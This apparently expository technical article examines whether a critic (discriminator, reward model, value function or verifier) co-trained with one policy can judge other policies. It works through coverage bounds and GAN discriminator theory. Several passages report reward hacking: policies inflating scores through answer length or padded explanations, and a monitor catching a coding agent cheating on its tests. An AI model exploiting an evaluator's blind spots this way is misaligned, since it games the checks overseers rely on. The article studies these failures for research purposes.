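# Can a critic trained alongside one policy judge other policies?

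## Policies, critics and what it means to train them together

In machine learning, a policy is a system that produces behaviour, such as a program steering a simulated robot, a language model answering questions, or an image generator. A critic is a second model, trained to score the policy's behaviour. Developers build critics because training needs far more judgements than people can supply, and for most tasks no formula computes what the developer wants. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by making its high-scoring outputs more likely, can use hundreds of thousands of scores in one run.

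Many critics learn from the policy they judge, with training alternating between the two. This often produces a policy that does its task well, but it doesn't establish how good the critic is, in particular whether its scores are meaningful for another policy's outputs.

### Kinds of critic

A discriminator learns to tell a policy's outputs from reference outputs. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) fitted a discriminator to separate GPT-5.1's answers from a small language model's, using eight measured features such as helpfulness, topic and length. Answers score higher the more they resemble GPT-5.1's.

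A reward model learns from preference or quality labels. In the standard recipe, each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the model learns to score the preferred answer higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) follows this recipe.

A value function predicts the reward that a policy will go on to obtain from a given point. The one that Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained takes a half-written solution to a mathematics problem and estimates the chance that the finished solution will be correct. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning often reserve the word "critic" for value functions. The wider sense is the useful one for the question of reuse.)

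Verifiers judge whether an answer, or a step towards it, is correct. For example, the judge model in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) outputs a probability that an answer is right. Monitors flag unwanted behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a monitor that reads a coding agent's written reasoning and picks out the cases where the agent is cheating on its tests.

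### One round of co-training

Co-training means updating critic and policy in alternation, each on what the other currently does. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, give a clean example. They wanted a small "student" model to imitate GPT-5-Chat, whose text they could collect but whose internals they could not inspect. One round of their loop has three parts:

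1. The student, which is the policy, writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The discriminator receives the student's response and GPT-5-Chat's response to the same prompt, and an update raises the score of the second relative to the first.
3. The student's own update makes its higher-scoring responses more likely.

By the next batch, the student's responses have changed slightly, so the discriminator has something slightly different to learn. Chi and colleagues actually update the student before the discriminator, but the order inside a round should matter little over many hundreds of rounds. Before the loop starts, they warm up both models on GPT-5-Chat's responses, because otherwise the discriminator separates the two sources too easily.

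Reward models can go through the same cycle, with human judgement as one of the steps. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the scheme that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. The policy starts out random and produces short stretches of behaviour. A labeller compares pairs of them, and the reward model fits the comparisons. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores before producing the next stretches.

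Recent work on language models varies when each model is trained. Several groups now co-train a policy with a model that writes or applies rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. *EvoLM* (2026) trains the policy for a fixed number of steps while the rubric writer is frozen, then trains the rubric writer while the policy is frozen. The judge that applies the rubrics stays frozen throughout. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) instead starts rubric training when the policy's rewards have stayed saturated for some time and so no longer separate good answers from bad. *ARCO* (2026) trains both models on the same batch of behaviour, although for the first few epochs the policy trains on task outcomes alone so that the critic has time to catch up. The paper's general argument for co-training is that every improvement in the policy exposes new failure modes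 to the evaluator.

The alternative is to train the critic once, freeze it, and then train the policy against it. Chi and colleagues also tried this, using a discriminator trained on the outputs of a warmed-up student and then frozen as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), far from GPT-5-Chat's style, whereas the co-trained version ran for thousands of steps without trouble.

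Wiliński and colleagues found the same pattern and traced it to one exploitable feature, answer length. Their frozen discriminator scored longer answers higher because length had initially helped separate the GPT-5.1 answers from those of the policy trained to imitate them. During training, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By then the discriminator scored the GPT-5.1 answer higher in only about 8% of random pairs. Refitting the discriminator during training kept correcting for this, and length stayed near 648 tokens. Freezing did hardly any harm once they removed length from the features. The frozen and refitted versions then beat the original model in 83.7% and 84.6% of decided comparisons.

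### Why people keep the critic

Even if co-training works this well, a developer has reasons to keep the critic as well as the policy. One is that reusing the critic can reduce labelling and training time. Li and colleagues used 901 GPU-hours and 563,200 labelled solutions in the run that produced their value function. They could then freeze it and train further with almost no new labels, and each training step took 28% less time. McKinney and colleagues note that a learned reward could also be used to train a new policy with a stronger algorithm or a different architecture than was available when the reward was learned.

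Critics also work as filters. Malik and colleagues list cleaning training data among the uses of reward models, along with best-of-N sampling, in which a model drafts N answers and the user gets only the highest-scoring one. A critic that gave comparable scores for any system would also let a developer compare two models, or check the next release for a fault the critic found in the last one. All these uses apply the critic to outputs it may never have been trained on.

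### Five tests of rising difficulty

"Does the critic generalize?" is too coarse a question, because the unfamiliar outputs can come from several places.

| Whose outputs the critic scores | What makes this harder |
|---|---|
| The partner policy, as it now stands | Little: the critic has just trained on outputs like these |
| Earlier checkpoints (saved copies) of the partner | The critic met such outputs long ago, and later updates may have overwritten what it learned |
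| Later checkpoints of the partner | The outputs are new, though they descend from familiar ones |
| An independently trained policy | Its habits and mistakes have a separate origin |
| A policy optimized against the frozen critic | Training actively selects outputs that the critic overrates |

The order is a rule of thumb based on coverage, the extent to which the critic's training data include the kind of output that the other policy produces. An independent model built from similar data may produce outputs more like the partner's earlier ones than the partner itself does after another month of training.

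Li and colleagues' value function shows how well a critic can do on the easier rows. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues froze the critic at step 800 of a co-training run. Its AUC was 0.96 on answers its partner policy produced near the end of the run and 0.94 on answers from steps 100 to 200. They then trained a copy of the policy for about 300 more steps with the true labels as reward, and the frozen critic's AUC on its answers showed no downward trend. The critic does well partly because its scores reflect how hard each problem is. When it had to rank several attempts at the same problem, its average AUC was about 0.84.

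### Ranking outputs and withstanding optimization

The last row of the table differs from the others because the critic's scores determine which outputs get produced. In the first four rows, someone collects outputs without regard to the critic, then checks whether the critic puts them in the right order.

Suppose that one output in a thousand is worthless but receives the top score. This fault barely affects the results of a test on random pairs, because such an output appears in only about one pair in 500. But if a user draws 1,000 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of keeping a worthless output is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because each rewarded output becomes more likely in the next batch, so worthless outputs can become more common than one in a thousand.

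In reward hacking, the critic's score rises without the policy getting better at the intended task. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to limited coverage in the critic's training data. Early in training, a high score usually goes with quality. Strong optimization then pushes the policy toward outputs that the critic's training data hardly covered, where the score depends mostly on surface features that had only correlated with quality, such as length or a confident tone.

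The value function with the excellent AUC, for example, gave longer answers lower scores than shorter answers to the same problem with the same outcome. This bias hardly hurt its ranking, but when Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, the policy's answers became 35% shorter within 87 steps, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 21.2% at the start to 17.1% at the end. They then corrected the score for length and reduced it to a yes or no, so that the policy earned nothing by pushing a score further above the cut-off. Three runs with this version lasted more than 300 steps without collapse and roughly matched training on true labels. Even then, as the policy changed, the share of answers the critic passed rose further above the share that were correct, from a gap of one percentage point or less to about five by step 300.

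A ranking test can warn of this if it includes the right outputs. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request, a task in which a program can compute the exact quality of every explanation. They then trained the model on scores from a cruder, hand-written checker, which gave credit whenever the features cited in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. The model could therefore earn credit by citing nearly every feature. The checker's score finished at 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Before training, they had run the checker on explanations that included deliberately padded ones, and it scored the worse explanation higher in about a fifth of the pairs. Without the padded examples, the test would have missed this weakness. In ten replication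 runs, true quality still fell, but by much less, so the test predicts the kind of failure better than its size.

Developers can learn something about training from a verifier's accuracy on given outputs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores rose steeply with a verifier that agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, but the panel did not confirm most of the increase. The policy later lost a quarter of its gain on an outside medical benchmark. With a verifier that agreed 92% of the time, the policy was still improving on that benchmark at the end of the run.

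A reward model's benchmark score only loosely predicts how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark and found a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling. But when they used 17 reward models to train a policy, high benchmark scores often failed to help if the reward model and the policy came from different base models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can improve a policy much more slowly than a less accurate one if the more accurate one gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores.

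Optimizing a policy against a frozen critic does not always make the critic unreliable. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, treats it as the general rule that a verifier under optimization comes to overestimate gains and loses its calibration (the match between its stated probabilities and actual success rates). The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is an exception. The paper calibrated it on answers from four other language models, froze it, and trained a new model on its scores for 100 steps. The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the new model's true accuracy. This was the hardest test for the judge, but the optimization pressure was fairly light, because the run was short and 57% of the groups of answers used for training had all eight right or all eight wrong, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from in those groups.

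### What a good partner policy shows

McKinney and colleagues argue that a critic has not necessarily captured the task just because a policy learned to perform well from its scores. If the policy behaves well but the reward function cannot train other policies, then in their view the procedure was a way of learning a policy, and the reward function was at most a helpful scaffold.

Co-training can produce a good policy without leaving a critic that judges other policies well. A long sequence of critics trains the policy. Each is fitted to the policy's current outputs and replaced before the policy can move far from them. A developer who saves the critic at the end keeps only the last one. That critic may never have had to steer a policy away from early-training mistakes, and nothing will now correct it when a policy drifts towards outputs that the critic misjudges. The trained policy's quality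 therefore shows only that the whole sequence of critics worked during training.

Two questions about the saved critic therefore need separate answers: whether it correctly ranks the outputs of a policy that was absent from its training data, and whether a new policy trained on its scores gets better at the intended task as the scores rise. McKinney and colleagues tested the second question by freezing a learned reward and training a new policy on it. They found cases where the new policy failed although the policy trained alongside the reward had done well.

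## What each kind of critic learns, and how much of it depends on the partner

A saved critic can give misleading scores for an unseen policy (one whose outputs were not in its training data). It may be inaccurate on unfamiliar outputs, or it may accurately estimate a quantity defined in terms of its partner, the policy it trained with. More data and a larger network can reduce the inaccuracy, but they don't change which policy the critic's target refers to.

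The problem depends on the critic's training target. A discriminator compares the partner with a reference, while a value function predicts the partner's own future success. Reward models and verifiers trained on preference or correctness labels have a target that doesn't involve the partner.

### Discriminators estimate a ratio of probabilities

Discriminators became popular through generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator, usually of images, against a discriminator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and worked out what an ideal discriminator learns.

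Write p(x) for the probability that the reference produces output x, and q(x) for the probability that the partner does. The discriminator outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that x came from the reference. Training maximizes the average of log D(x) over reference outputs plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over partner outputs. A given x turns up in the first average with weight p(x) and in the second with weight q(x), so it contributes

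p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

An ideal discriminator can set D(x) separately for each output, so it can maximize each contribution on its own. The slope of the contribution with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which reaches zero at

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The score is often log(D*(x)/(1 − D*(x))), which equals log(p(x)/q(x)). It is positive when the reference produces x more often than the partner does, and negative when the reference produces x less often.

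Take a task with only three possible outputs:

| Output | Reference p | Partner q | D* | Score log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.14 | −1.79 |

C scores low because the partner produces it six times as often as the reference does. The partner's average score is −0.75 and the reference's is 0.56. The partner can therefore raise its score by producing fewer Cs, which also makes it imitate the reference more closely.

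With the scores frozen, an unseen policy that always outputs A averages 0.92, above the reference's own 0.56, even though it never produces B or C. The discriminator never learned to penalize an excess of As because its partner produced too few of them. If co-training continued with the new policy as the partner, the ideal score of A would fall to log(0.5/1), or −0.69, and the policy would lose its advantage.

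More generally, any policy's average score equals its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old partner minus its KL divergence from the reference. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the policy that always outputs A, the two divergences are 1.61 and 0.69, which gives 0.92 again. A frozen discriminator therefore raises a policy's score for being unlike the old partner. That increase helps the partner improve, but it means little for a policy with a different history.

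A different partner can change the ranking of the outputs. Against a partner with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the ideal scores of A, B and C are −0.18, 0.69 and −0.69. B now ranks above A, though the reference is the same and both discriminators are perfect.

The frozen scores are exactly the right reward when training starts from the partner and uses a KL penalty of strength 1. Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from its starting point. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β: each output's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). If the starting policy is the partner and β is 1, the new probability is q(x) × p(x)/q(x), which is p(x), so training reproduces the reference. A policy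 that starts from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead ends at about 0.78, 0.21 and 0.02. It already produced A too often, and training on the frozen scores makes it produce A even more often.

A designer who knows the partner's output probabilities can recover log p(x) by adding log q(x) back to the score. Some imitation-learning methods build the discriminator so that the policy term cancels in this way.

Discriminators for language models often compare two responses to the same prompt, as in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the ideal score is still a log ratio, plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant cancels when responses to the same prompt are ranked, but it makes comparisons across prompts meaningless. A developer therefore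 can't tell which of two models is better by comparing their average scores on different sets of prompts.

The ratio's denominator is the negative distribution, the mix of policy outputs that the discriminator learns to score low. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives response A 80% of the time and response B 20%, while the student does the reverse. A then scores 2.77 above B. If half the negatives instead come from earlier students that gave the two responses equally often, the gap shrinks to 2.01, even though the teacher hasn't changed. The paper uses such a mixture to steady training.

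### Where the ideal discriminator has nothing to say

If neither the reference nor the partner ever produces x, every value of D(x) is equally good, because both terms of x's contribution are zero. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator does not need to be defined there. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, likewise state the optimum only for outputs that at least one of the two sources can produce. A neural network still returns a score for other outputs, but that score depends on the network's design, its random starting weights and what it learned from similar outputs. If an unseen policy produced a fourth output in the example above, the critic could give that output any score.

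Language models give every string a positive probability, so for them the ratio always exists in theory. This makes little practical difference, because training uses a limited number of responses. Ma and colleagues train on 192,014 teacher responses, which will almost certainly not include a particular response with a probability of one in a billion.

The scores also become uninformative when the partner succeeds. If q equals p, D*(x) is 1/2 and the log ratio is zero for every output the two can produce, so a policy that always outputs C would score exactly as well as the reference. An actual discriminator may behave differently because it trains on finite samples, and Thanh-Tung and colleagues show that it can separate those samples even when the two sources are identical.

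### A value function belongs to one policy

Suppose a proof is half finished. One policy completes it correctly 9 times in 10, and another 3 times in 10, so its value is 0.9 for the first policy and 0.3 for the second. If a critic trained with the first policy outputs 0.9, it is exactly right for that policy but overstates the second policy's chances by 0.6.

The critic can also rank half-finished proofs incorrectly for the second policy, because policies have different strengths. The first might do better from an algebraic start and the second from a geometric one. If the second policy were weaker by the same factor everywhere, the ranking would still be correct.

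*General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) calls this dependence on a single policy a limitation of value functions. The limitation also applies to earlier checkpoints of the partner. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) points out that a value function loses information about old policies as training updates it to follow the current one.

A critic may depend only mildly on its partner when the other policy it judges is closely related to that partner. Li and colleagues' frozen value function kept ranking answers well as a copy of its partner trained further, partly because a problem that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the next.

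Even a strong general-purpose model has trouble estimating value for a policy it knows little about. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 partial solutions to mathematics problems, written by a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and asked for the chance that the small model would finish each one correctly. They took the true value to be the share of correct endings when the small model continued each solution several times. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164. It fell to 0.129 when the prompt gave the small model's size and average success rate and told GPT-5 to infer the small model's ability from the partial solution. A critic built from Qwen3-8B-Base and trained on the policy's outcomes had an error of 0.051.

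Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's weakness to its lack of knowledge about the policy. That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The description removed only about a fifth of GPT-5's error, and training could also have taught the small critic about the problems and the scoring scale. Their further tests vary the problems but not the policy, so they don't show how well the trained critic would judge another policy.

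How much harm a wrong value does depends on how training uses it. Many algorithms use the value only as a baseline. They subtract it from the reward the policy obtained and reinforce behaviour that did better than predicted. An error in the baseline makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction, because the baseline doesn't depend on what the policy does next. Shan and colleagues give this as a reason why value functions resist reward hacking. This protection disappears when training uses the value itself as the reward, as in the run by Li and colleagues that ended in shorter, less accurate answers.

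### Step-level verifiers with rollout labels

Some verifiers judge each step of a solution. People can label the steps, but this is expensive. A cheaper alternative uses rollouts, in which a policy finishes the solution several times from a given step. The step's label is the share of rollouts that end correctly.

That share is an estimate of the policy's value at that step. A verifier trained on such labels is therefore a value function, and its scores depend on which policy did the rollouts. Suppose the last step of the half-finished proof is valid, and a step counts as good when more than half the rollouts succeed. The step will usually count as good if the first policy does the rollouts and as bad if the second does. A faulty step can also get a good label if the policy doing the rollouts is strong enough to detect and correct the error.

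A more lenient rule can reduce the dependence on the partner. If one success in eight rollouts is enough for a good label, the weaker policy gives the valid step that label with probability 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%, and the stronger policy almost always does. But the lenient rule also labels more faulty steps as good, since it takes only one rollout that succeeds by luck.

Before reusing a step-level verifier, a developer therefore needs to know where its labels came from. If people marked each step as valid or invalid, the training target doesn't depend on any policy. If the labels came from rollouts, a low score may only mean that the model that generated them tended to fail after that step.

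### Critics that take the policy as an input

One remedy is to give the critic a description of the policy as an extra input, so that it can learn how value varies from one policy to another.

Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, trained a network to predict a policy's average total reward from a "fingerprint", a record of how the policy responds to a set of artificial situations. Every policy is given the same set, and training also adjusts the situations to make the responses more informative.

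They tested this on a task in which a cart balances a pole and the maximum score is 100. They generated 1,000 random policies and discarded any that averaged above 30. After training the network on the rest, they took five new policies and adjusted the policies' weights to raise the predicted score. Linear policies reached about 70, and policies with several layers became nearly optimal from all five starting points. When the network received a plain list of weights instead of the fingerprint, the multi-layer policies did not improve.

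Faccio and colleagues did use the plain weights, and found that this could work for small policies. On a simulated swimming task, they trained a critic for 100,000 time steps, froze it, and trained five new linear policies on its predictions alone. The new policies averaged a return of 297, while the best policy in the critic's training data had reached 225. Multi-layer policies gave similar results only in the simplest environments.

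In these experiments, the critics passed the hardest of the five tests, in which new policies train against the frozen critic. The tasks were small, though. In a second swimmer experiment, Faccio and colleagues trained the critic on a fixed set of short fragments of behaviour. New policies trained against it reached a return of 237, then fell to 167. That was still far above the 58 of the best policy in the data, but a developer without access to the true returns wouldn't have known when to stop. Harb and colleagues recommend limiting the number of steps and checking periodically that the true performance is still rising.

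Tang, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function*, measured prediction error directly. They created 20,000 random policies for a simple walking task, trained the critic on some and tested it on others. The average loss was 1.782 on the known policies and 2.071 on the unseen ones, about 16% higher. They also followed policies through ordinary training on simulated robots, comparing a critic given a policy description with a conventional value function. The critic with the description almost always had a lower error on the next version of the policy, before either had trained on it.

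Their theory explains why the next version of a policy is a fairly easy case. When the critic trains on one policy, its error on a second policy is at most a fraction of its earlier error plus a term that grows with the distance between the two policies. That term is small for successive checkpoints, which are close together, but may be large for an independently trained policy.

Performance depends heavily on how the policy is described to the critic. With learned descriptions, Tang and colleagues' algorithm scored about 40% above the standard version in most environments. With raw weights, it scored below the standard version in all six environments, and on one walking task the score fell from 1,505 to 317.

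A language model has far too many weights for them to serve as a description of the policy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*, instead describe the policy by whether it solved each of 256 problems. From this record, their critic predicts whether the policy will solve a new problem, before the policy has written anything. They trained the critic on roughly 740 checkpoints from the training runs of three models. On problems absent from training, its AUC for separating the problems a policy solves from those it fails was between 0.69 and 0.71, against 0.51 to 0.56 for a conventional value function. The AUC stayed stable when they trained on early checkpoints and tested on late ones, and when they trained on weaker models and tested on stronger ones.

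This critic predicts how well a policy will do on a problem and doesn't judge the answer. It needs 256 graded results from each new policy, but no retraining. *$V_{0.5}$* (2026) uses it as a ready-made baseline during reinforcement learning.

A critic that takes a policy description as input needs training data that cover policies as well as outputs. Tang and colleagues warn that the error on new policies can be large, because a critic usually trains on far fewer policies than situations. They could generate 20,000 policies because each was a tiny network with random weights. Nobody has 20,000 independently trained language models, and Zhang and colleagues' 740 checkpoints come from only three starting models.

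### Predictors of human or correctness labels

Once an answer is complete, its correctness doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. Nor does the answer to the question of which of two responses a given group of people would prefer. The target of a reward model or verifier trained on such labels therefore stays fixed when the policy changes. (The labels can still be wrong. If people overlook errors in persuasive answers, then the critic will learn to overlook them too.)

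The partner still matters, because it supplied the training examples. What remains is a problem of coverage.

A short derivation shows how much coverage can guarantee. Let e(x) be 1 if the critic misjudges output x, and 0 otherwise. The critic's error rate on the partner is the sum of q(x)e(x) over all outputs. On a new policy that produces x with probability π(x), the error rate is the sum of π(x)e(x), and each term of this sum equals

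(π(x)/q(x)) × q(x)e(x).

Let C be the largest value that the ratio π(x)/q(x) takes for any output. Putting C in place of the ratio can only make the sum larger, so

error on the new policy ≤ C × error on the partner.

If the critic misjudges 2% of the partner's outputs and C is 30, its error rate on the new policy's outputs is at most 60%. The error reaches 60% in the worst case, where all the critic's mistakes concern one kind of output that makes up 2% of what the partner produces and 60% of what the new policy produces. Training a policy against the frozen critic pushes towards this case. If the new policy produces something that the partner never does, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

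For language models, C grows very quickly with the length of the response, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences multiply. Suppose the new policy makes each token of some response 5% more likely than the partner does, for example 0.42 instead of 0.40. Over 200 tokens the ratio is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. Multiplying this by an error of 2% gives a bound far above 100%, which is uninformative. To keep the bound below 100% for a 200-token response, the ratio per token has to stay below about 1.02.

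C depends on the single most extreme output, however rare it is. Huang and colleagues instead use the coverage coefficient, which averages the ratio π(x)/q(x) over the new policy's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error on the new policy is at most the square root of the product of the coverage coefficient and the error on the partner. Suppose that 1% of the new policy's outputs are 30 times as common as they were under the partner, and that the rest are about as common under both. The coefficient is then 1.28, and an error of 2% on the partner gives a bound of 16%, compared with 60% using C.

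A KL penalty during training also limits the ratio. Huang and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty has strength β, the optimal policy makes no output more than exp(R/β) times as likely as the starting policy does. When R/β is 2, C is at most 7.4, and a critic with a 2% error on the starting policy's outputs has an error of at most 15% on the optimized policy's. When R/β is 10, C can reach 22,000, so the error bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A stronger penalty tightens the guarantee but leaves the policy less room to improve.

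A loose bound doesn't prove that the critic will fail. The derivation treats every output as a separate case, as if the critic could learn nothing about one response from another. But almost every 200-token response is new to the critic, including the next one from its own partner. A critic that judges its partner's new responses well must already generalize beyond the exact responses it was trained on.

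The relevant ratio may therefore be much smaller than the one between whole strings. Suppose a critic's chance of error depends only on a response's topic and length, whichever policy wrote it. Then C depends only on how often the two policies produce each combination of topic and length. If the new policy writes about the same topics at similar lengths, C is close to 1, even if the two policies never produce the same string. The assumption fails when the new policy makes different kinds of mistakes in responses of the same topic and length, such as subtler errors in proofs.

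Networks may extrapolate well or badly, and a developer can't predict which from the bound. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* stayed close to a new model's true accuracy, but the reward models that Malik and colleagues tested often did poorly at training policies from other base models, despite high benchmark scores.

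## What a discriminator of limited size cannot detect

An actual discriminator has a fixed number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so it can compute only some scoring rules, whereas an ideal one can give every possible output its own score. It misses any difference between policy and reference that those rules don't pick up. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out how large the missed differences can be.

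### A distance defined by a class of discriminators

A class of discriminators is the set of all scoring rules that one network design can compute, one for each setting of its parameters. Arora and colleagues define the distance between two distributions μ and ν as the best result that any discriminator D in the class achieves in telling them apart:

d(μ, ν) = max over D of { average of φ(D(x)) over μ + average of φ(1 − D(x)) over ν } − 2φ(1/2).

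D(x) lies between 0 and 1, and φ turns it into a payoff. The last term makes the distance d zero when the best available discriminator does no better than answering 1/2 every time. The distance is the original GAN objective plus a constant when φ(t) = log t, and the largest gap between a discriminator's average scores on μ and ν when φ(t) = t. When the discriminators are neural networks of a given size, d is called the neural net distance.

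The earlier reference produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With φ(t) = t, a policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 is at distance 0.4 from it if the class contains every scoring rule, because a discriminator can then give A a 1 and C a 0. If every discriminator in the class gives A and C the same score, the distance is zero, even though the policy produces C five times as often as the reference does. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a distance can be small because the policy resembles the reference or because the class is too weak to detect the difference.

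### Why stronger distances fail on samples

The obvious remedy is a larger class of discriminators. If the class contains all functions and φ is the logarithm, d is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. That divergence is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions that share no outputs. If φ(t) = t and the class contains every function whose scores for any two outputs differ by no more than the distance between them, d is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

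Both distances are zero only when the distributions are identical. But developers have only samples, and Lemma 1 of the paper shows that distances estimated from samples can be badly wrong. The lemma compares m draws from a reference distribution with the distribution itself. Each draw is a list of n independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/n. When n is large, two independent draws almost always lie about 1.41 apart.

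The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distribution and the m points sampled from it is log 2, its maximum, however large m is, because a discriminator can give the sampled points a 1 and everything else a 0, and a fresh draw practically never coincides with a sampled point. The Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1 for any m that grows only polynomially with the dimension n, because nearly all the probability has to move at least 1.2 to reach the closest sampled point. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32-by-32 colour image, the chance that two draws fall within 1.2 of each other is below 10⁻³², so even with a billion billion sampled points, almost every fresh draw would be more than 1.2 from all of them.

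Two separate samples from this distribution are also at least 1.1 apart, though the true distance is zero. A policy that has memorized the training examples and repeats them at random has a measured distance near zero, though its true distance exceeds 1. The memorizing policy therefore scores better on samples than a perfect policy does.

### Why samples are enough for the neural net distance

Write p for the number of parameters in the discriminator. Theorem 3.1 says that the neural net distance between two samples is within ε of the true distance, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), if each sample contains at least

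m = c p Δ² log(L L_φ p/ε) / ε²

outputs. Here c is a constant, φ takes values between −Δ and Δ, L limits how fast the discriminator's score changes with its parameters, and L_φ limits how fast φ changes with the score. With these limits fixed, m is of order p log(p/ε)/ε². The dimension of the outputs does not appear. L can be exponential in the number of layers, but only its logarithm matters.

The proof has four steps:

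1. Fix one discriminator before drawing the sample. The chance that its average payoff on m outputs is off by more than ε/4 shrinks exponentially in mε²/Δ².
2. Training chooses the discriminator after seeing the sample, so the bound has to cover all of them at once. Lay a finite grid over the parameter settings, fine enough that moving from any setting to the nearest grid point changes no payoff by more than ε/8.
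3. The logarithm of the number of grid points is of order p log(L L_φ p/ε). With m as large as the theorem requires, the chances of failure, added up over the whole grid, stay below e^(−p).
4. For a discriminator off the grid, the error is at most ε/8 + ε/4 + ε/8 = ε/2. The two distributions together contribute at most ε. If no discriminator's result is off by more than ε, the best result isn't either.

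The number of essentially different discriminators is thus only exponential in p. The chance of a misleading average is exponentially small in m, so a sample size m roughly proportional to p makes the averages reliable for all discriminators at once.

The bound also holds at every step of training (Corollary 3.1), even though the reference examples stay the same, because the argument covers every discriminator whatever the policy is, and the policy supplies fresh outputs each time.

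### A memorized sample passes the test

The proof has an awkward consequence, Corollary 3.2. Let μ be the reference, and let μ̂ be a policy that has memorized m random reference outputs and picks one of them at random. By the argument above, the average of φ(1 − D(x)) over μ̂ is within ε/2 of its average over μ for every discriminator in the class. Replacing one average with the other gives

d(μ, μ̂) ≤ max over D of { average over μ of [φ(D(x)) + φ(1 − D(x))] } − 2φ(1/2) + ε/2.

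Arora and colleagues require φ to be concave, so the expression in square brackets never exceeds 2φ(1/2). The distance is therefore at most ε/2. A discriminator with p parameters cannot tell the reference from about p/ε² memorized outputs, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 10⁸, so a policy that can produce only about a hundred million different outputs could pass, or about 1.6 billion if we include the logarithm. Many tasks have far more plausible outputs than that. For example, a 200-token text with two plausible choices at each token has about 10⁶⁰ versions.

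More training examples don't help the discriminator, because the limit comes from its size. A search for copied training data might also find nothing. As Arora and Zhang (2017) point out in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, the policy's few outputs can all be absent from the training set.

The corollary shows that such a policy is possible, but it doesn't predict that training will find one. The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) includes a lemma that large enough generators can approximate any finite sample as closely as desired, so a large enough generator can represent such a policy. But training might steer the generator away from such solutions for reasons the theory doesn't cover.

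Each memorized output is a good reference output, so only variety is missing. The critic's failure to detect this does little harm if it is used to filter out bad answers one at a time, but a lot if the policy is meant to imitate the reference's full range.

### The best discriminator and the saved one

The distance in Theorem 3.1 takes a new maximum over the class of discriminators for every pair of distributions, so the theorem compares each policy with the reference using the discriminator that is best against that policy. It does not guarantee anything about a single trained discriminator, which is one member of the class, fitted to the policy it was trained alongside.

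In the three-output example, a saved discriminator misses a gap even though the class contains every scoring rule and there is no sampling error. The partner produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With φ(t) = t, the best discriminator gives A and B a 1 and C a 0. The reference then averages 0.9 and the partner 0.4, so their distance is 0.5. An unseen policy with probabilities 0.9, 0 and 0.1 also averages 0.9 under this saved discriminator, the same as the reference. A discriminator fitted to the new policy would give B a 1 and A a 0, which reveals a gap of 0.4.

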